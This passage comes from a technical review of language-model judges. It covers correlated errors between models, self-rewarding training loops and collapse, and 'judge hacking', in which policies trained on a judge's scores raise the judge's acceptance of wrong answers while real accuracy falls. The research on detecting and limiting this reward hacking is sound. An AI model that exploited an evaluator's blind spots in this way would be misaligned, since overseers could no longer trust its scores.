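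Gains also depend on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it. A judge that learned the same false fact as the generator has no other way to find the right answer.

### Strong models from different developers

Choosing a judge from another company may not prevent shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the exam questions with 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. A Google model and one from the company Writer also chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

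Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this. The cause is uncertain, though similar training data and methods are obvious candidates.

Recent work suggests that leading models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Across all six leading models in the study, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The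 correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07.

Mistakes in the reference labels could produce some of this correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges that were right 95% of the time and made independent errors would still appear to have errors correlated at 0.33, because their correct answers on the mislabelled pairs would be counted as errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed their estimate for ten open-weight judges, but those judges made many more mistakes of their own, so the test is weak evidence about the most accurate judges.

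Strong judges can also have more correlated errors than weak judges and still fail together less often. Two judges with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong on about 5% of pairs. The smaller open models, with 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16%. Replacing a strong judge with a weak one to get independent errors could easily make selection worse.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar loss of independence in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulation of independent judges. Answers were scored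 against the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Other evidence on the most capable models is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief, because both would miss each outcome by the same amount. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. With 62 questions, that result is compatible with anything from about −0.13 to 0.36, so it gives some reason to doubt that all strong models fail alike but doesn't prove that these two fail independently.

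Using a judge from a different model family may make no difference. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a system in which some models propose evidence for and against a claim and an auditor model decides what each quotation establishes. Using an auditor from another family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

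In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap in their errors, but the effect on accuracy varied. Adding five small open models to the six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed panel's majority vote was correct on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved together. On 300 pairs about the safety of responses, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

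## What happens when a model is trained on its own scores

Training a model on its own scores changes what it writes, whereas using the scores for selection only picks from outputs it can already produce. If the same weights also judge the outputs, training changes the judge too, so a judge that was reliable at the start may not stay reliable.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the standard form of this training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of graded answers, then repeated four steps:

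1. Sample. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. Score. Under a grading prompt, the same model gives each answer up to five points. It does this three times, and the average is the score.
3. Pair. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. Prompts on which the two scores are equal drop out.
4. Update. Preference training on these pairs produces a new model, which is both generator and judge in the next round.

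The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ is the loser, π(y) is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of the round. The constant β was 0.1. The formula does not depend on how good either answer is, so at the start of a round a mislabelled pair gets the same weight in the update as a correctly labelled one.

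Two rounds of training on its own scores raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became better at grading, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The grading prompt may have contributed to the lack of improvement, because it awards points for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and organisation, and none specifically for correctness.

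*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. In the original loop, the pairs only teach the model to write better answers, and any improvement in its grading is a side effect. In the new method, the model grades each answer 11 times, compares different gradings of the same answer, and trains on the gradings it prefers. The method also picks the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score, because the judge favors longer answers and would otherwise make them longer every round. Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with a length rule, so training the judge added about 4 points. This training is unlikely to remove an error that affects both the answers and the grading, since a model that calculates 14 × 14 as 197 will probably also prefer the grading that accepts 197.

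*CREAM* (2024) weakens the training signal when successive versions of the model rank the same answers differently. The more the rankings disagree, the more weight the update gives to the reversed preference, which cancels part of the original one. On five tests with answer keys, a Llama 3 model averaged 80.2% before self-rewarding, 81.0% after one round and 80.7% after two. With CREAM, it averaged 81.7% after one round and 83.4% after two. This method should reduce the effect of labels that are close to random, but it will usually miss mistakes that successive versions share, because their rankings will agree.

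The training signal can also run out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that winners and losers became more alike as Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own scores. According to GPT-4o mini, the difference in quality between them shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The direction of a DPO update depends on the difference between the gradients for the two answers, and Wang and colleagues show that

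‖∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)‖ ≤ C · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the answers' internal representations and C is a constant for the pair. As the representations converge, the update fades. Their remedy takes losers from the original model and winners from a temporary model trained one step ahead, whenever these score lower or higher than the current model's own answers. With similar computing resources, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4%, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The current model still does all the scoring, so the remedy keeps the loop moving without correcting its judgments.

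Some newer systems update the judge more often. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a Gemma 4 model writes eight arguments for each prompt and compares all 28 pairs in both orders. The judge's weights change at every training step instead of once a round.

Win rates under another language model can't establish that rising self-scores reflect better answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) includes a test with an answer key, in which a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. After one round, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs with different random seeds, and fell slightly in the other two. The share that matched the answer key stayed between 23% and 25% in all five.

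### Rewarding confidence and agreement

A simpler loop needs no grading prompt. The system can sample many answers and reward those that match the most common one, or reward each answer according to the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. In a large sample, A will nearly always be the most common answer, so A earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If each update doubles the odds of A against the rest, the probabilities are:

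| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

If A is correct, accuracy nearly doubles without anyone supplying the answer, but if B is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 2% after five updates. Even a perfect outside judge would then struggle to help, because the model rarely samples B.

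Rewarding a model for confidence makes it favor its most likely answer even more. When the reward is log p, where p is the probability the model gives its answer, the ideal update in the simplest case squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In one example, the probability of answer A rises from 0.50 to 0.66, then 0.87, then 0.98 over three updates.

Training a model on its own scores can look like learning when it only makes the model give its most common answers more often. If a model's most common answer is right on 60% of questions but a single sample is right only 50% of the time, training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy to 60%. The model then gives in one attempt the answer that a majority vote would have given before training. Accuracy can rise further only if training on some questions also improves the model's answers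 to others.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out when adding exploration, meaning any term that keeps the answers spread out, prevents this collapse. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is its own probability, and an added term of strength c pulls all n possible answers towards equal probability. There are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, one answer ends up ahead, and it is almost always the one that was most probable at the start.
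- If c is above n / [4(n − 1)], all answers end up equally probable.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

With three answers, the boundaries are 0.333 and 0.375. At c = 0.3, A settles at a probability of 0.72 and B and C at 0.14 each, whichever answer is right. Because this kind of exploration treats all answers alike, it can keep B among the samples but can't change the order of the answers, so B never overtakes A.

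Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the collapse happens. A strong enough bonus for rare answers can prevent it. Many reinforcement learning methods divide the rewards in a group of G samples by their standard deviation. Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus added before this division needs a strength above 1/log(G − 1), or 0.37 for 16 samples. They calculate that a bonus added afterwards needs to be two to three times as strong.

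In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the MATH-500 problems, adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and increased the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers was right. But single answers were less accurate than without the bonus. Exploration is therefore most useful when something other than the model's own agreement can be used to pick out the right answer later.

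### Taking the label from another view

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make agreement harder to exploit. They point out that a model rewarded for confidence may repeat a few highly probable tokens, while one rewarded for consensus may settle on a consistent wrong answer. One version of their method rephrases each question and uses the most common answer to each wording as the label for answers to the other.

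Another version takes the labels from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's own past weights:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model

If α is 0.99, the teacher moves only 1% of the way toward the current model at each step, so a sudden change in the model affects it gradually. A third version uses the teacher and the rewritten questions together. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model after training on mathematics problems with different rewards. AMC and AIME are competitions, and AIME is the hardest of the four tests.

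| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | School maths | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Self-certainty | 80.2% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 15.7% |
| Low entropy | 80.2% | 87.2% | 49.5% | 15.6% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rewritten questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
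| Teacher and rewritten questions | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

Rewritten questions averaged 60.3% over the four tests, as good as the answer key, while the majority vote averaged 58.6%. Stability is the more important benefit, because Zhang and colleagues found that the older self-rewards often worked at first and then collapsed as training continued.

Every reward, including those for certainty alone, raised accuracy on school mathematics from 28% to at least 81%. Much of this training probably teaches the base model to produce answers it could already work out. On AIME, where the most common answer is more often wrong, none of the three new versions beat the majority vote, although the differences are small. A model that makes the same mistake on both wordings of a question will still reward that mistake.

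### How accurate the self-scores need to be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how accurate a model's scores must be for the loop to help. Their measure, self-reward fidelity, is

fidelity = average of [1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|]

where r is the model's score and o the reference label, both between 0 and 1. The average covers answers that the current model writes. For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which model and reference agree.

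The main experiments used questions from a safety dataset. The model judged each of its answers as safe or unsafe, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. After three rounds of self-rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and its fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%.

The smaller Llama 3.2 3B began with 88.6% safe answers but a fidelity of only 71.8%. After three rounds of the same training, just 45.4% of its answers were safe, even though nobody had altered its prompts or labels.

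Fidelity can be misleading on its own. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9% on Llama 3.1 8B's first answers, higher than the model's actual fidelity, but it could not have chosen between them. Fidelity can also fall without any change in the judge. The fidelity of a judge that calls every answer safe equals the share of safe answers, so it falls as the answers get worse. Llama 3.2 3B ended with a fidelity of 44.4%, almost exactly its share of safe answers.

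To vary fidelity directly, Zhu and colleagues changed some of Llama 3.1 8B's labels before the first update. With the original labels, at 84.8% fidelity, the share of safe answers rose by 2.3 points over three rounds. At 80.6% it rose by 0.3 points, at 76.3% it fell by 6.1, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3. At 17% fidelity, the share fell to 11.6%. Correcting wrong labels raised the final share to as much as 95.6%.

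In this experiment, gains therefore turned into losses somewhere between 84.8% and 72.1% fidelity, and a drop of about 8 points was enough to make training harmful. The turning point varies by model. Llama 3.2 3B's answers stopped improving when fidelity was around 75% to 77%. Training can also fail when fidelity is high. In one stress test on exam questions, Qwen3-4B finished with 87.7% fidelity but slightly lower accuracy than it started with.

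Checking fidelity takes few reference labels. Estimates based on 32 labelled answers each averaged 90.5% for a healthy run (standard deviation 3.0 points) and 73.3% for a damaged one (4.3 points).

### Freezing the judge

Bad labels can harm any preference training, so these losses alone don't show that the changing judge caused them. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B the same first update, with the same altered labels. In later rounds, one copy used its current weights as the judge (a live judge), while the other used a stored copy of the original weights (a frozen judge). Both copies kept learning and writing new answers, and no more labels were altered. The figures below show percentage-point changes in the share of safe answers. Those for the first update are derived from the totals over three rounds.

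| Fidelity of first labels | First update | Later rounds, live judge | Later rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, the altered labels lowered answer quality by half a point in the first update. Quality then fell by a further 12.8 points with the live judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. At 76.3% fidelity, the first update improved the answers, and quality fell only afterwards. The bad labels evidently damaged the model's judging before they visibly damaged its answers. This is the best evidence that a judge that changes with its generator can make errors grow.

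Freezing the judge stopped most of the later decline but didn't reverse the loss from the first update. At 17% fidelity, the model lost almost 30 points in that update and recovered none of them, even though the frozen judge was as reliable as it had been at the start.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. They come from one model and one task, and the later loss with a live judge didn't rise steadily as fidelity fell. It was 9.2 points at 67.8% fidelity, less than at 72.1%. The pattern recurred when Zhu and colleagues ran stress tests on the training prompts instead of changing labels. Quality dropped in the first round with either judge, then kept falling only with the live one. In a separate check of one stress test on Qwen2.5-7B, grading the answers with a small safety model instead of GPT-5 changed the final quality score by at most a point.

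Three rounds may also be too few to show a frozen judge failing. The frozen judge in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* failed within 150 training steps. Freezing the judge does little harm when labels are fairly good. With unaltered labels and prompts, Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with a live one.

### How one update changes both roles

Zhu and colleagues explain the damage through gradients. A gradient is the direction in weight space that increases a loss fastest, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. Let L_answer be the loss for writing answers and L_judge the loss for judging them, both measured against correct labels. A step of size η on the answers changes the weights θ by −η∇L_answer. For a small step, the effect on judging is

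change in L_judge ≈ −η · (∇L_answer · ∇L_judge)

If the dot product is positive, every sufficiently small step that improves the answers also improves the judging. This result, the paper's first proposition, could explain why self-rewarding often helps at first.

The second proposition covers training on unreliable labels, which replace ∇L_answer with a corrupted gradient g. If g · ∇L_judge ≤ −γ for some positive γ, then the judging gets worse for every step size in the range

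0 < η < 2γ / (B · ‖g‖²)

where B limits how quickly the gradient of the judging loss can change. Suppose there are only two weights and ∇L_judge is (1, 1). A correct answer gradient of (2, 1) gives a dot product of 3, so a step of 0.01 lowers the judging loss by about 0.03. If bad labels turn the answer gradient into (−2, 1), the dot product is −1, and the same step raises the judging loss by about 0.01.

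These propositions follow almost directly from what a gradient is, so they matter only if real gradients conflict in this way. Zhu and colleagues found that they can. In most parts of the network, the gradients for answering and judging pointed in broadly similar directions when the labels were correct, but conflicted during a stress test.

Low fidelity alone doesn't guarantee a conflict, because bad labels may weaken the answer gradient without reversing its effect on judging. The propositions also cover only a single step on a fixed set of answers. They show how bad labels can make the judge worse, but they don't prove that the process must continue until the model collapses; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

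### Shielding the judge from updates

If the danger is that training on answers alters the judging, one solution is to remove the part of each update that does so. Zhu and colleagues' method, called Projection Decoupling Defense, uses 16 fixed question-and-answer pairs. At the start of each round it works as follows:

1. For each pair, compute a verdict score, log P(safe) − log P(unsafe).
2. Find the gradient of each verdict score, which is the direction in weight space that changes it fastest.
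3. Collect these directions in a matrix Q, whose columns are at right angles to one another and have length 1.

During the round, the method replaces every planned change to the weights, Δ, with

Δ − α · QQᵀΔ

QQᵀΔ is the part of the change that lies along the protected directions, and α is the share of that part to remove. With α = 0.5, a planned change of (0.4, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.3) if only the first direction affects the verdicts. To a first approximation, the verdict scores on the 16 pairs then change half as much as they would have. The method needs no reference labels and added 2.4% to the training time.

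With ordinary prompts, projection changed the quality of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B by at most 0.3 points. But after three rounds, 84.4% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers were safe with projection and only 45.4% without it, compared with 88.6% before training.

In one stress test, projection did worse than a frozen judge on one model and better on another. Llama 3.1 8B finished with 74.5% safe answers under ordinary self-rewarding, 85.2% with projection and 87.7% with a frozen judge. Qwen2.5-7B finished at 81.7% with projection, but with a frozen judge it fell from 86.6% to 79.1% in the first round and recovered only to 79.4%. Removing random directions of the same size did much worse, at 66.2%, so the benefit seems to come from protecting the directions that affect judging.

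Projection removes good changes to the judge as well as bad ones. Zhu and colleagues checked what it had removed from Llama 3.1 8B's updates, using reference labels that the method does not use. In the stress test, 76% of the removed part would have worsened the judging and 15% would have improved it. In ordinary training, the figures were 40% and 45%, so projection blocked slightly more useful learning than harm. The protection is also fairly specific to the task. Pairs taken from the safety questions improved safety by 10.7 points in the stress test but added only about 3 points on exam and reasoning questions.

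### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. Their reward is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer, and they describe the starting model by

κ₀ = average of 1 / (probability of the model's most probable answer)

For the question with answers A, B and C, this would be 1/0.5 = 2. A model that spreads its probability over thousands of answers has a κ₀ in the thousands. Fu and colleagues show that a single round can fail badly from such a start. After T rounds with n samples each, however, the share of prompts on which the most probable answer still has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

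[1 / (γδ√n)] · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of its top two answers. Only the second term depends on the starting model. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout training, and that training can reach the ideal updated model. The assumption about c is strong for long answers. If the top answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003. With n = 10,000 and γ = 1, the bound is then greater than 1 for any δ, so it gives no guarantee.

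A bigger limitation is that the theorem counts a model as failing only if it gives its top-ranked answer too little probability, whether or not that answer is right, so a model that answers 197 with a probability of 0.999 counts as a success. Fu and colleagues describe this process as a move towards internal consistency, and Hwang and Hwang would call much the same outcome collapse. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the failures seen in experiments. It also doesn't directly cover loops like Yuan and colleagues', where the scores come from written verdicts instead of the answer's own probability.

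### Training the judge on separate labels

A judge can also improve during training. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together: a Challenger that writes difficult tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. The Challenger and Solver started as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and the Judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1.

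After each round, the Judge trained on new pairs of answers whose labels didn't depend on its own scores. In half the pairs, the Solver's answer counted as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver had trained to answer well. In the other half, the models split a task into parts, solved each one and combined the results, and this combined answer counted as better than the Solver's direct one.

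Over ten rounds, the Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain was largest on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This matters for training because a policy can easily exploit a judge that favours polished writing. When Chu and colleagues froze the Judge, the Solver improved for three rounds at about the same rate as with a Judge that kept training, then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. R-Zero, an earlier method that rewards the majority answer, peaked after two rounds.

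Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, agreed with only about 55% of the first-round labels. It agreed with 88% of those that favoured the Solver over the Challenger but only 21% of those that favoured the combined answer, and there were equal numbers of each. It preferred the combined answer in more than half of the pairs only from the fourth round. The wrong labels may have done little harm because each round changed the Judge only slightly, with eight training steps at a low learning rate.

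J-Zero is consistent with the frozen-judge experiment. In Zhu and colleagues' loop, training on answers changes the judge as a side effect, whereas J-Zero's Judge has its own weights and labels, so updating the Solver can't alter it. A changing judge can evidently help when it learns from a signal that doesn't depend on its current scores. Chu and colleagues suggest that a single language model might eventually fill all three roles, but they haven't tested whether its judging would still improve.

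## Whether shared representations make the judge easier to exploit

A judge that shares weights or training data with its generator tends to share some of its mistakes. It seems natural to conclude that the generator can also exploit such a judge more easily when it trains on the judge's scores. The argument has three steps:

1. Training on a judge's scores finds the judge's false positives, the wrong outputs that it accepts.
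2. If the judge shares the generator's representations, many of its false positives are outputs that the generator already writes.
3. The generator will therefore exploit a related judge sooner, or more deeply, than an equally accurate judge that is unrelated.

The overlap matters because reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that the policy samples. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang sampled 64 answers per training step. At that rate, a kind of mistake found in 5% of the policy's answers appears about three times per step, while one found in 1 in 20,000 appears about once in 310 steps, which is longer than any of Wang's runs.

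Two judges can be equally accurate on a general benchmark even if the one related to the generator accepts more of that generator's mistakes. If researchers instead match the judges' accuracy on the generator's own outputs, they remove this difference before training starts. Relatedness can then matter only if training moves the generator towards outputs that fool the related judge more than the unrelated one. Most of the available evidence concerns judges matched on the generator's outputs, so it doesn't cover the initial difference that a developer may face when picking a judge by its benchmark score.

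### Training does find the false positives

Wang's example of judge hacking described earlier came from one of 12 pairs of policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the frozen judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wang recorded the share of the policy's answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted for 11 of the pairs, and it grew in all 11. Average accuracy on those problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairs. With a small OLMo judge, acceptance of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's answers went from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

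To check whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with an answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy's rose by only 2.2 (−1.5 to 5.9), so it may not have been able to learn much from any reward in 150 steps. Still, its accuracy did not collapse as it had with the weaker judges.

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary mistakes. Wang examined 220 of them and found that 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. None relied on strange strings of text. This fits the idea that training mainly uses errors the policy was already inclined to make.

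How much a generator can gain this way depends on how often it is wrong. With the earlier symbols p for accuracy and T and F for the acceptance of right and wrong answers,

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − p)F − p(1 − T)

and this gap can never exceed 1 − p. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests the limit with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. When the answer format left little room for reasoning, the model began at 21% accuracy. After training it accepted 94% of its answers, of which 20% were right, so the gap was 74 points out of a possible 79. When the model could reason at length, it began at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points. A generator that is nearly always right has little to exploit, whichever judge it trains against.

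### Whether a related judge accepts the same mistakes

The same experiment gives some evidence on overlap. After the Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts, other models judged its answers without further training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. The last column shows the rise in that share divided by the largest possible rise.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise in points | Share of possible rise |
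|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the generator itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |

The rise in wrong answers accepted, measured in points, is larger for every Qwen judge than for the two unrelated judges, Gemma and Llama. But Gemma accepted the most wrong answers before training, which left it less room to get worse. As a share of the possible rise, Gemma's result is worse than those of the two larger Qwen judges. Only Llama was clearly more resistant, and that could be due to something other than its being unrelated.

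To separate relatedness from a judge's general toughness, researchers need generators from at least two families. If d(X, Y) is how far generator X's training raises judge Y's acceptance of wrong answers, then

effect of relatedness = ½ [d(A, A) + d(B, B) − d(A, B) − d(B, A)]

A judge that is hard for everyone to fool appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so its toughness cancels out.

A rough version of this calculation is possible for Qwen and Gemma, because the Gemma model described earlier also trained on its own verdicts. In the three runs where its pass rate rose, Gemma's acceptance of its own wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. An unrelated Qwen3 judge's acceptance of Gemma's wrong answers rose at least as much, from 35% to 62% in one of those runs and 64% in another. With the midpoints of these ranges, the formula gives an effect of about 3 points. This probably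 overstates the effect of relatedness, because each generator had trained only against the related judge.

A model that judges its own answers doesn't necessarily accept many wrong ones. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, while Qwen3 4B accepted 65% of its own. Using an unrelated judge reduced exploitation but didn't prevent it. When a Qwen generator trained against a Llama judge, the final gap between acceptance and accuracy was 40 points, compared with 53 to 64 points for Qwen models that trained against themselves. The Llama judge may have helped only because it was stricter from the start.

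### Comparing judges from different families

Wang's experiment comes closest to testing the conclusion of the argument, since the policies trained directly against judges from three families. Wang measures the depth of exploitation as

depth = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start and F the share it accepted between steps 101 and 150. A depth of 0 means no change, and a depth of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. These are the results for the 0.5-billion policy. The AUCs are for the policy's answers before training, and the last column shows when the depth first reached 0.5.

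| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Depth | Steps to a depth of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 0.37 | 192 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 0.82 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 0.67 | 44 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 0.85 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 0.83 | 39 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 0.99 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 0.98 | 19 |

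Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the policy exploited the Qwen judge least, even though the two belong to the same family. The Qwen judge was also the most accurate of the three, and its accuracy may have outweighed a real disadvantage from being related to the policy. The result therefore doesn't settle whether shared representations make a judge easier to exploit.

Qwen 3B, Llama 8B and OLMo 7B make a fairer comparison, because their AUCs and starting error rates are nearly the same. The policy exploited the Qwen judge sooner and more deeply than the Llama judge, as the argument predicts. But it exploited the unrelated OLMo judge just as quickly as the Qwen one, and slightly more deeply. Among the three weakest judges, Llama was again harder to exploit, and OLMo was about as easy to exploit as Qwen. If relatedness were the cause, the OLMo judges should have been as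 hard to exploit as the Llama ones. Something about the Llama judges seems a better explanation, but the experiment didn't include a Llama policy, so it can't show whether they would also be harder for a related policy to exploit.

These comparisons used two to four runs per pair, one kind of task, and judges that answered Yes or No without reasoning first. They could easily miss a moderate effect of relatedness, though they should have shown a large and consistent one.

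### The judge's ability and the capability gap

The judge's ability, rather than its relatedness to the policy, may explain why it is easy to exploit. Weak judges may be easy to exploit whatever the policy (the judge-capability account), or exploitation may depend on how capable the judge is compared with the policy (the capability-gap account). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy.

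In one experiment, researchers trained a policy model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge alone solved about 67% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that, soon overtook the judge, and peaked at 72.6%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Training with an answer key instead of the judge raised accuracy to 77.3%. Weakening the judge further made the policy exploit it faster.

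That last result fits both accounts, since weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap. It doesn't show whether relatedness matters, because both were Gemini models and Kenton and colleagues did not train against an unrelated judge.

Wang tried to separate the two accounts by comparing pairs with different gaps. The gap is

logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)], so a larger number means a judge further ahead of its policy. The 0.5-billion policy with the Qwen 3B judge had a gap of 2.40, and the 1.5-billion policy with the Qwen 7B judge had a gap of 1.49. If the gap set the pace, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead it reached a depth of 0.5 after 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, and ended at 0.82 compared with 0.41. A second comparison of this kind came out the same way.

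Over all 12 pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Judges with higher AUC tended to be harder to exploit, but 12 pairs are too few to establish that AUC predicts depth better than the gap does. Wang had only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did. The case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which a policy becomes more capable than its judge, is therefore largely untested here.

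Wang's results suggest that the earlier warning against replacing a strong judge with a weaker but unrelated one applies to training as well as to selection.

### Shared context with the weights held constant

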